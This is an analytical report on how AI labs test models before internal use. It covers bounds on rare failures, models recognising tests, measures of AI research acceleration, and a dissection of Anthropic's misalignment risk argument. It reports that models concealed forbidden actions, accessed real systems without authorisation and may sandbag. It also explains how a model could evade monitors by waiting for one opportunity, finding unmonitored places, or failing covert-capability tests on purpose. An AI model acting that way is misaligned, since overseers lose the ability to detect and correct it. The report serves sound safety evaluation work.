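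Rare events are also hard to measure, and OpenAI does not expect the method to work for anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

### How much a clean test can show

Suppose a company runs n test sessions and sees no severe event, such as an attempt to steal credentials. If each session has probability p of such an event, and the sessions are independent, the chance that none occurs in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. The largest p compatible with this result at the usual 95% confidence level makes that chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

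| Clean sessions | 95% upper bound on the rate | Events this would allow in a million later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Even if 3,000 test sessions produce no severe events, a million later sessions could still produce up to 1,000. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that.

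Anthropic estimated that early versions of Mythos Preview took actions they seemed to know were forbidden, and then tried to conceal them, in less than 0.001% of interactions. Even at 0.001%, and counting each interaction as a session, 3,000 sessions would have only a 3% chance of including such a case, and a team would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance. The February team could therefore have done everything well and still missed this behaviour.

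The formula also assumes that test sessions resemble real ones, but most test sessions are much shorter. Suppose each of the 3,000 test sessions has 20 steps and the risk is the same at every step. If no severe event occurs in those 60,000 steps, the upper bound is one event in 20,000 steps. A real session of 1,000 steps could then have nearly a 5% chance of a severe event, about 50 times the bound for a 20-step session. If severe events occur only after several hours, when the model has run into repeated obstacles, short sessions provide almost no evidence about them.

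Test sessions are often not independent either. If a team writes 30 scenarios and runs each one 100 times, it has 3,000 sessions but may have learned about only 30 situations. At the extreme, if every run of a scenario has the same result, the bound is 3/30, or 10%.

A severe event could also occur without anyone noticing. If the monitor catches only half of such events, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Mythos Preview's skill at covert side tasks adds to this concern. So does an error Anthropic found in its training process, which accidentally trained models on their written reasoning in some runs. Anthropic tries to avoid such training because it may teach a model to conceal its thinking, and many monitors rely on the written reasoning.

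### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave well in a test because it has noticed that it is being tested. The evidence for such evaluation awareness is now strong, although the figures depend heavily on how researchers measure it.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from standard tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. These results show that the model can tell standard tests from real use when asked, but not that it thinks about the distinction while working.

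In 26.8% of sessions designed to detect scheming, GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned in its written reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Such thoughts also appeared to affect its decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without writing this down, so Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity. It found evidence that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. Anthropic thought this rate was low enough that the tests, together with its other evidence, gave it a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations.

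That seems fair for typical behaviour. Even if sessions in which the model suspects a test are worthless as evidence, the other 71% still count. That would leave 2,130 of 3,000 clean sessions and raise the upper bound only from 0.1% to about 0.14%.

The calculation overestimates the number of useful sessions for studying severe and rare behaviour, because the model is unlikely to be equally suspicious in every session. It is more likely to suspect a trap when the company's master keys are within reach than when it is asked to fix a small bug. If it becomes suspicious in nearly all sessions that offer such access, very few useful ones may remain for studying the behaviour that matters most.

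Both companies have partial remedies for models recognising that they are being tested. Deployment simulation replays real work, which removes many of the clues, and this is probably the best argument for it. Anthropic's steered variant addresses the problem more directly by suppressing the model's awareness that it may be in a test. But the altered model is not quite the one staff will use, and the change could affect its behaviour in other ways.

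A mistaken belief about testing can also make a model behave worse in the real world. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, the evaluators had told the models that their environment was a simulation. When the models found evidence that they were on the real internet, they may have interpreted it to fit that belief. Anthropic has not finished investigating, but it now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The recommended wording still applies if the tester is wrong about the connection.

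### A fixed time or a fixed standard of evidence

In February, Anthropic fixed the length of the test and accepted whatever evidence the team could gather in that time. Staff therefore know when to expect a decision, and even a company in a hurry can accept a day's delay. A fixed-length test is also much better than the previous practice of having no separate test.

Outside testers usually get longer before a public release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists two weeks for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and eight days for the biosecurity group SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. These periods are also short, but they give an agent time to finish a task that takes two days, which is impossible in a 24-hour window.

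With more time in February, the team could have run more sessions and looked for less blatant failures. But the AI auditor would still have had trouble faking long sessions, and a small group of testers would still have used the model in fewer ways than the whole staff would.

The alternative is to fix the standard of evidence and let the test take as long as necessary. OpenAI's September proposal would do this by requiring safety documentation before a training run continues. OpenAI aspires to full safety cases, but acknowledges that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

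The difficulty in pre-use testing is choosing the standard. To show that severe events occur less than once in a million sessions, a company would need about three million sessions without one, and those sessions would have to resemble real work. If the rule specified only the number, staff could meet it with three million easy tasks. A standard that could be met in a day might add little to what Anthropic already did. Some evidence can come only from real use, so pre-use testing might never meet a very strict standard.

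A sensible rule would probably specify the kind, number and length of test sessions, and require the tests to catch a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. When the evidence falls short, the company can still grant limited access. For example, if the longest realistic test lasted two hours, the company could let staff run the model for about two hours at a time, but not overnight until someone has tested it overnight.

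## Measuring how far a model can do AI research

Developers measure how much AI research a model can do separately from how well it behaves, because even a well-behaved model can create risks once thousands of copies are working on the next one. If such a model takes over most of a company's research, its stronger successor will arrive sooner, and staff will have less time to prepare for it. Staff will also read a smaller share of the work, so a rare fault is more likely to get into the next model unnoticed.

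Anthropic gives two further reasons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers in the policy, including help with weapons. Once models do much of a company's research, they may also produce much of the evidence about their own safety, and Anthropic wants developers at that point to consider that a model may have manipulated this evidence. An alignment assessment that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence when the model being tested is a capable researcher that helped to write or grade the tests.

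### Where three companies set their thresholds

| Company and level | When a model reaches it | What follows inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research (version 3.4) | It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost; or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further | Planned: logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for problems; alignment assessments; ambitious security research; risk reports with outside review |
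| OpenAI, High in AI self-improvement | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical in AI self-improvement | It works as a superhuman research scientist; or it brings a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
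| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Developers have used it to speed up AI development, and progress has become substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security; a review of the remaining risk before high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | It could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | The same review, with stricter security |

Only OpenAI's Critical level would stop work outright. The measures in Anthropic's row are plans, and the company writes that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. It does promise to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, no competitor will soon have one, and Anthropic cannot yet argue strongly that it has contained the risk. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic has not matched their precautions.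 Anthropic would consider pausing in other cases too, but its policy would allow a model that crossed the threshold to stay in daily use.

The levels also differ in how early a company can apply them. Before staff start using a model, testers can at least try to judge whether it could replace a researcher. A change in the pace of progress becomes visible only after staff have worked with the model for some time, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether they may start. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by counting an expected doubling of the pace as well as an observed one.

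Anthropic has reworded its definition of the doubling twice since February. Version 3.0 described AI that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Version 3.1, in April, specified that capabilities must improve twice as fast. This is much harder to reach than doubling researchers' productivity, because experiments need computing power as well as people, and doubling the labour does not double progress. If effective compute grows ninefold in an ordinary year, as in the policy's example, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9²).

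Version 3.4, in July, addressed the possibility that progress holds steady only because AI contributes more and more to it. Suppose good ideas became so scarce that progress without AI would fall to half its usual pace, and models then doubled it. The company would depend on AI for half its progress, but the measured pace would not change. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because the two effects might keep cancelling out and the trend might continue.

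### Benchmarks and their ceiling

In a task benchmark, testers give a model a piece of research with a measurable result, such as making training code run faster, and compare its score with an expert's. They can run the benchmark on a checkpoint before any staff have access, which makes this the most convenient evidence for a pre-use review. But in February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored close to the maximum on most of the company's automated tests of research ability, so those tests could no longer help rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

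If the longest task in a set takes an expert eight hours, a perfect score shows that the model can do eight-hour tasks, but not whether it can do forty-hour ones. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because experts usually have to do them first to provide a comparison.

METR summarises its results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR cautions that a "two-hour" task would take two hours for a new hire or a contractor who doesn't know the project. An experienced engineer might finish it much sooner. An estimate also needs some tasks that the model fails, so the available tasks limit how long a time horizon METR can measure. Based on METR's tests of public models,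 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Benchmarks may also overstate ability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons from benchmarks (the length of tasks that agents can complete at a given success rate) with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

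Part of that gap probably comes from Naam's method, which converts scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons instead of measuring them directly. METR's assumption that the person doing the task is a newcomer explains some more of it. But real research also has vague goals, old code and results that nobody can grade automatically. In a pre-use review, a failure on a benchmark is therefore still informative, but a model with a perfect score could be anything from a useful assistant to a replacement for the research staff.

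### The trend in overall capability

Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress, so the most direct evidence is a graph of overall capability over time. The company has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. If the score starts rising twice as fast, the pace of progress has doubled by this measure.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR could include models that Anthropic never released, because the company told it when each one became available to most of its staff.

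The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

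The results also depend on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and noted that a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger. Anthropic's threshold uses a stricter baseline. Progress must be twice the fastest pace the company has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

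A graph also cannot show why progress sped up. In April, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. It had interviewed the people involved but said it could not publish the supporting details. By October, METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps 80%, though it called this estimate subjective and very uncertain. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Anthropic's threshold requires only that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of a doubling, so the main open question is whether the pace has doubled.

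Trend lines are of little use for the first decision about a new model, because it takes several models to establish a change in the trend. By then, staff have been using those models for months.

### What staff report

Companies also ask employees how much the models help them. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on such a survey to argue that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the framing may have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the company had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

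METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model could not do this work, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. This evidence is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but it accumulates only after release, so it cannot help anyone decide whether to use a new model internally.

People are also bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, recalls an experiment from early 2025 in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Today's tools are far better and Anthropic's staff have much more practice with them, so there is no reason to expect the same result. But the experiment shows that self-reports can be wrong even about the direction of the effect.

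In March 2026, the median respondent to an Anthropic survey estimated a fourfold increase in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised the company for publishing the number without the question or how long people had spent answering it. Redwood argued that if Anthropic did not find the survey meaningful, it should have said so or left it out. By October, staff who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls put the average increase at about twelvefold for their own work with the best internal model. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls also don't measure how much faster research moves overall, because a researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the computing power to run it.

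### Records of real use

Logs of agents' actions avoid the problem of faulty memory. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that works under human direction and can handle clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI did not explain how this intern compares with the mid-career engineer in its High threshold.

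Two months later, OpenAI followed up with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that serves a trained model, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

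The mix of tasks also changed, so the rise from 23% to 46% does not necessarily mean that the agents became twice as good. With success rates of 79% on monitoring and 25% on inference code, an even split of tasks would average 52%. If staff then shifted the split to 80% monitoring and 20% inference code, the average would rise to 68% with the same model. Staff learn what agents can do and delegate accordingly, but they may also give better agents harder tasks, which lowers the rate.

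For the September figures, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task succeeded, and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, the published success rates are too high. Agents also often needed help with longer work. In the six months before September, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

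The logs give a better picture of which parts of research the agents do. OpenAI sorted agent output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. In the November interviews, staff complained about the agents' research judgement and said that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. If planning is the main task that agents cannot yet take over, a change in how much of it they do would be a better warning sign than another rise in the number of finished coding tasks.

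Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights each task by the time people would spend on it. It also depends partly on Claude's own ratings, which is awkward because Anthropic worries about whether its models judge one another fairly.

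### From finished tasks to overall speed

A simple formula connects the share of work that AI does with the overall speed-up. Suppose a project takes people one unit of time. AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times faster. The project now takes (1 − p) for the human part plus p/s for the AI part, so the speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 46% of the work (p = 0.46) ten times faster than people (s = 10), the project takes 0.54 + 0.046 = 0.586 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.7. A faster AI would add little, because the human part would still take 0.54 of the original time. Even if the AI worked instantly, the speed-up would be only about 1.85. To double the overall speed, AI working ten times faster than people would have to do about 56% of the work.

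OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that staff chose to delegate, so it can't be used as p, which is a share of all the work. Staff delegate what they expect an agent to manage and keep much of the rest. Suppose a team has 100 hours of work, delegates tasks worth 30 hours, and the agents complete 46% of them. The agents have done 13.8 hours of work, so p is 0.138 and the speed-up is 1.14. If staff also spend three hours checking the results, the speed-up falls to 1.10.

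The success rate could also understate how much agents contribute. An agent that fails may still write code that saves a researcher an hour, and the 46% excludes tasks that an agent finished after a little human help. Anthropic's 26% is closer to p because it covers all of the company's research and development and weights tasks by working time. With s = 10, using 26% for p gives a speed-up of 1.3, not counting the time people spend on supervision.

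The formula is also too rigid, since it assumes that people keep doing every kind of work in the same proportions. In practice, they do more of whatever has become quicker to do. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa points out that this would be impossible if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions and coding used to take half of researchers' time. In that case, people could at most double their code output, even if coding became instant, because the other work would take up all their time.

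Kwa therefore uses a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which extra code always helps, but by less and less. If code output rises by a factor of M and coding used to take a share β of a researcher's time, total output per researcher rises by a factor of M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, that is √8, or about 2.8. The estimate drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with the most important code. If AI also uses nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, the estimate drops to around 2. Researchers may also be producing code of little value. Kwa says METR's own staff have done this, for example by making a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project.

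AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because researchers compete for the same computing power. Kwa borrows a rough estimate in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power held fixed, a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.8 (2.83^0.55), and doubling the pace of progress requires a gain of about 3.5-fold. Reaching OpenAI's Critical level, which is five times the 2024 pace, would require a gain of about 19-fold.

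The same exponent can be used to check the staff surveys. A fourfold gain in output would mean progress had sped up by a factor of 2.1, and a twelvefold gain would mean 3.9. Anthropic stated in April that the acceleration was "well short" of a doubling, and METR estimated a pace of around twice the old one in October. Unless labour matters even less than Kwa assumes, staff are probably overestimating how much useful research the models add. But Kwa's exponents are also uncertain, and Kwa notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

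### The charge that thresholds move

Anthropic's changes to its threshold give critics some good arguments. In October 2024, the company set the threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher, or that could dramatically accelerate progress. In March 2025, it split these into two thresholds. On 10 February 2026, it decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower one, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult. Two weeks later, it rewrote the whole policy. The current version no longer uses the entry-level researcher as a threshold and refers instead to the company's entire research staff.

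Anthropic removed the old line when it seemed about to cross it, but the removal had less practical effect than the timing suggests. Crossing the line would have required Anthropic to describe the dangers from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. It was already publishing such reports for its strongest models, and the current policy provides for the same kind of analysis once models have extensive access and a moderate ability to act covertly, whether or not they can replace a researcher. Anthropic said it rewrote the policy as a whole because it no longer wanted to promise safeguards regardless of what its competitors did, since stopping alone might leave the least careful developers in the lead.

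Anthropic gave narrower reasons for the two later revisions. It described version 3.1 as mostly a clarification, made after readers pointed out the ambiguity. For version 3.4, it explained that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". That aim is a fair reason to leave out a case in which progress is level. But a company whose progress is level only because AI does half the work depends on its models as much as one that is accelerating, and would find them just as hard to withdraw. Anthropic writes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible, but it has not added any for automated research. There is therefore no formal step between routine use and the point where AI comes close to taking over the research staff's work.

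Companies can also leave a threshold unchanged but be generous in judging whether it has been crossed. In its public risk report in August, which covered the unreleased Model 2, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed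 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the uncertainty. No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. A company that acts only once it is sure will probably have been past its own threshold for some months. When OpenAI was similarly unsure about Astra's cybersecurity ability, it applied stricter rules before it had confirmed the rating. A company could treat research ability the same way and consider the threshold crossed as soon as two lies within the plausible range. Under that rule, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would already have been enough to trigger Anthropic's planned measures.

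## Writing the risk assessment and signing it off

To decide whether staff may use a model, someone has to weigh its test results against the company's safeguards, judge how much risk remains, and accept or refuse that risk. Anthropic does this in a short review before staff get a new model, and in a risk report it publishes periodically on its main models and safeguards together. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, and its argument on misalignment covers a model that nobody outside the company could use.

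### Model 2

That model was Model 2, the most capable one Anthropic had on 15 July, the report's coverage date. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's description of it as "overall slightly more capable" than Claude Mythos 5, stronger in some areas and weaker in others. Staff used both models heavily, and Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. The report also mentions Model 1, which was similar to the Mythos models. Anthropic did not expect to use it widely, even inside the company.

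Model 2's lead depends on the measure. On Anthropic's capability index it led by only 1.5 points, which *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, equates to about a month of progress. The gap was much wider on CoBench, a test in which models look for the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which lowers that model's score, so Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is probably the fairer comparison.

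thezvi suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal tasks and did not spend much effort on its general skills. If so, the capability index understates the change that matters for internal use, since staff were using the model for research and engineering. Anthropic was itself less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports. Axios quotes its explanation that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

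### How Anthropic divides up the risk

The misalignment argument considers an AI that tampers with an organisation from inside, the same threat model as in the April update on Mythos Preview. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. A model could hold back effort on safety research in general, or sabotage particular projects. It could plant hidden flaws in code, or poison training data, to help later models. It could copy its weights to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It could also interfere with research at other AI companies or with decisions in major governments.

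Anthropic then sorts misalignment by how much the company knows about it and how widely it appears. Known misalignment is a kind that the company has reason to think exists. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in circumstances so narrow that tests could miss it.

For each kind, the expected harm is a product:

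expected harm = probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm the company fails to prevent

The claims in the report supply rough values for these terms, which the LessWrong guide collects:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | No value given | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
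| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when multiplied by harm (claim 4) | Included in the previous column | Low (claim 5) |

The last two risks in the total are harm by some route that Anthropic did not list (claim 7) and misalignment that a person or an AI creates on purpose (claim 8).

The formula is true by definition, as thezvi points out, so it adds no evidence, but it does show where the argument is weak. Anthropic gives no upper limit for the harm pervasive misalignment could cause and has only modest confidence that it could prevent that harm. The case against this worst outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

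### Whether the models could hide misconduct

Claim 1, which is not in the table, supports most of the other claims. Anthropic argues that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate models and limit the harm they do. If models cannot hide misconduct, the absence of visible misconduct is good evidence that little occurs.

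The support comes mainly from evaluations in which the models did poorly at reasoning without written working, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. But a model with strong covert abilities might recognise such a test and do badly on purpose. Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation and accepts that several other claims would fail if claim 1 were false. The gains that Mythos Preview showed in covert side tasks and silent reasoning in February had also counted against claim 1.

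A worked example shows how much the risk estimate depends on this claim. Suppose researchers initially put a 5% chance on a model having pervasive misalignment, and their tests would expose it 95% of the time if the model could not hide it. After clean tests, the probability falls to about 0.26% (0.0025 ÷ 0.9525). If the model can hide it and the tests would expose it only 20% of the time, the probability after clean tests is about 4% (0.04 ÷ 0.99). The safeguards would also work less well against such a model. If they let through 90% of the harm instead of 30%, the two effects together make the remaining risk about 46 times as high.

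Nobody can be sure which case holds, so an assessor has to average over both. With these numbers, even a 10% chance that the model can hide would account for more than four-fifths of the total risk. An assessor who mostly assumes claim 1 is true would be examining the smaller part of that risk.

### Known and unknown misalignment

Anthropic accepts that its models misbehave, but argues in claim 2 that the misconduct it has seen comes from models trying too hard to complete their tasks, that none of it was catastrophic, and that it has found no covert misalignment. The incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview broadly fit this description. But Anthropic acknowledged that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect. When it rated the harm from known misalignment as low, it had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of at least one serious incident, which involved Mythos 5 and occurred during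 cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, has four supports:

- Anthropic trained earlier, weaker models in similar ways and found no severe pervasive misalignment in them.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to notice.
- Training is unlikely to produce a model that misbehaves widely in use after showing no sign of it in training.
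- The alignment assessment gave misalignment many chances to show itself, and Anthropic believes the assessment holds up even if models sometimes notice a test.

The argument from earlier models assumes claim 1, because a misaligned model that could hide its misalignment would also have left a clean record. The argument is weakest when a new model differs a lot from its predecessors, which is also when a company most needs reassurance. The argument from deliberately misaligned models shows that crude misalignment is visible, but it provides little evidence about subtler kinds. Anthropic became less confident in this second argument after the incident at OpenAI that involved Hugging Face.

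thezvi thinks evaluation awareness undermines the alignment assessment more than Anthropic acknowledges, especially if the model is dangerous. Developers who know what they will measure also tend to train models that do well on those measurements, even if they don't mean to. Anthropic had Claude review the risk assessment, and that review raised the same concern. thezvi still accepts claim 3 on Anthropic's definitions, because a problem that appeared nearly everywhere would probably have been noticed by now. That seems right for Model 2 if it is a typical Claude model, which outsiders have to take on trust.

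Claim 4 covers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic's arguments for this claim are similar to those for claim 3, but it is less confident in them. A model might be misaligned only when it believes it is not being tested, and then more tests of the same kind would not help.

Anthropic therefore adds that current models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, because too many steps would have to go right. This is reasonable today but could quickly stop being true. If a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at each step of a ten-step plan, the whole plan has about an 11% chance of working (0.8^10). At 95% per step, the chance rises to about 60%. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

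### Preventing harm from internal use

In claim 5, Anthropic argues that it would probably stop known or context-dependent misalignment before it led to catastrophe. For reversible harm, it argues that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, some of them in monitored settings, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then fix the problem.

If monitors cover half of the places where a model can act and catch half of the attempts there, each attempt has a 25% chance of being caught. Over ten attempts, the chance of catching at least one rises to 94% (1 − 0.75^10). The argument therefore works best against clumsy, repeated misconduct. A model that waited for one good opportunity, or worked out which places were unmonitored, would be much less likely to be caught.

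Staff also have to recognise dangerous misconduct when they see it, and thezvi doubts that it would stand out, because staff already see and tolerate some misconduct. He also points out that Anthropic discovered this summer's unauthorised access to real systems only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

In assessing irreversible harm, Anthropic concentrates on a model that escapes with its weights or runs a hidden copy of itself inside the company. It argues that it would probably contain either one before it led to catastrophe. thezvi finds this argument vague and sees no reason to assume that an escaped Model 2 would be anything but very bad. For hidden flaws in code, Anthropic relies partly on its belief that a remedy should be possible and that it would invest in one if required. This promise would be more convincing if the company specified what would make the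 investment necessary.

In Claim 5, Anthropic also considers catastrophic harm from customers' use unlikely compared with harm from internal use, because customers make less use of the models and use them more conservatively. By the company's estimate, then, the main risk begins when staff get the model, well before any release. A sign-off that waited for release would come too late to cover most of the risk this part of the report describes.

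In Claim 6, Anthropic claims only that it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if it had failed to notice pervasive misalignment. thezvi rejects even this, because such misalignment would already have escaped every test meant to find it.

The remaining claims cover what the formula leaves out. Anthropic believes its eight routes cover the plausible dangers (claim 7), mainly because it tried hard to think of others. thezvi compares this to grading a method on the examples used to develop it. Safeguards against the eight dangers Anthropic studied are weak evidence of protection against one it missed. The definition of misalignment also excludes honest mistakes, so the argument doesn't cover an agent that corrupts a training pipeline through sloppy work, however much damage it does.

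On deliberately created misalignment (claim 8), Anthropic argues that a capable backdoor would be difficult to hide from its monitoring, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. The second argument is weaker, because someone might tamper with a model for a limited purpose, such as commercial advantage, and cause far more harm than they intended.

### Why the rating rose to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" in February and raised the rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company thought its eight claims probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain, so the change does not measure how dangerous Model 2 is.

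thezvi agrees with the caution but not with the suggestion that "very low" was still defensible. Anthropic rates deliberately created misalignment alone as a low risk, and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium". The labels are too loose to decide between these views, because Anthropic has not tied them to probabilities. One reader might take "low" to mean one chance in a hundred, and another one in ten thousand.

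The rating also has no fixed consequence. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain whether the benefits justify the risk, but it sets no maximum rating above which staff would have to stop using a model. After the increase, the company had to explain itself but kept Model 2 in use. The published argument is still useful, because readers can see which assumptions it needs and challenge each one, as thezvi did. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR in October, about two months after the company had approved it, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

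### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's 28 September safety-case proposal contains initial guidelines for a different decision, which is whether a frontier training run may continue. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company announced at about the same time that it had paused training of its latest model after increasing reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

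The guidelines have three parts, which 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes in some detail. The safety case should first cover the technical safeguards:

- To keep training from producing misalignment, people and automated tools review the data, adjust the graders and repair practice environments that reward cheating. Staff also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour to suit them.
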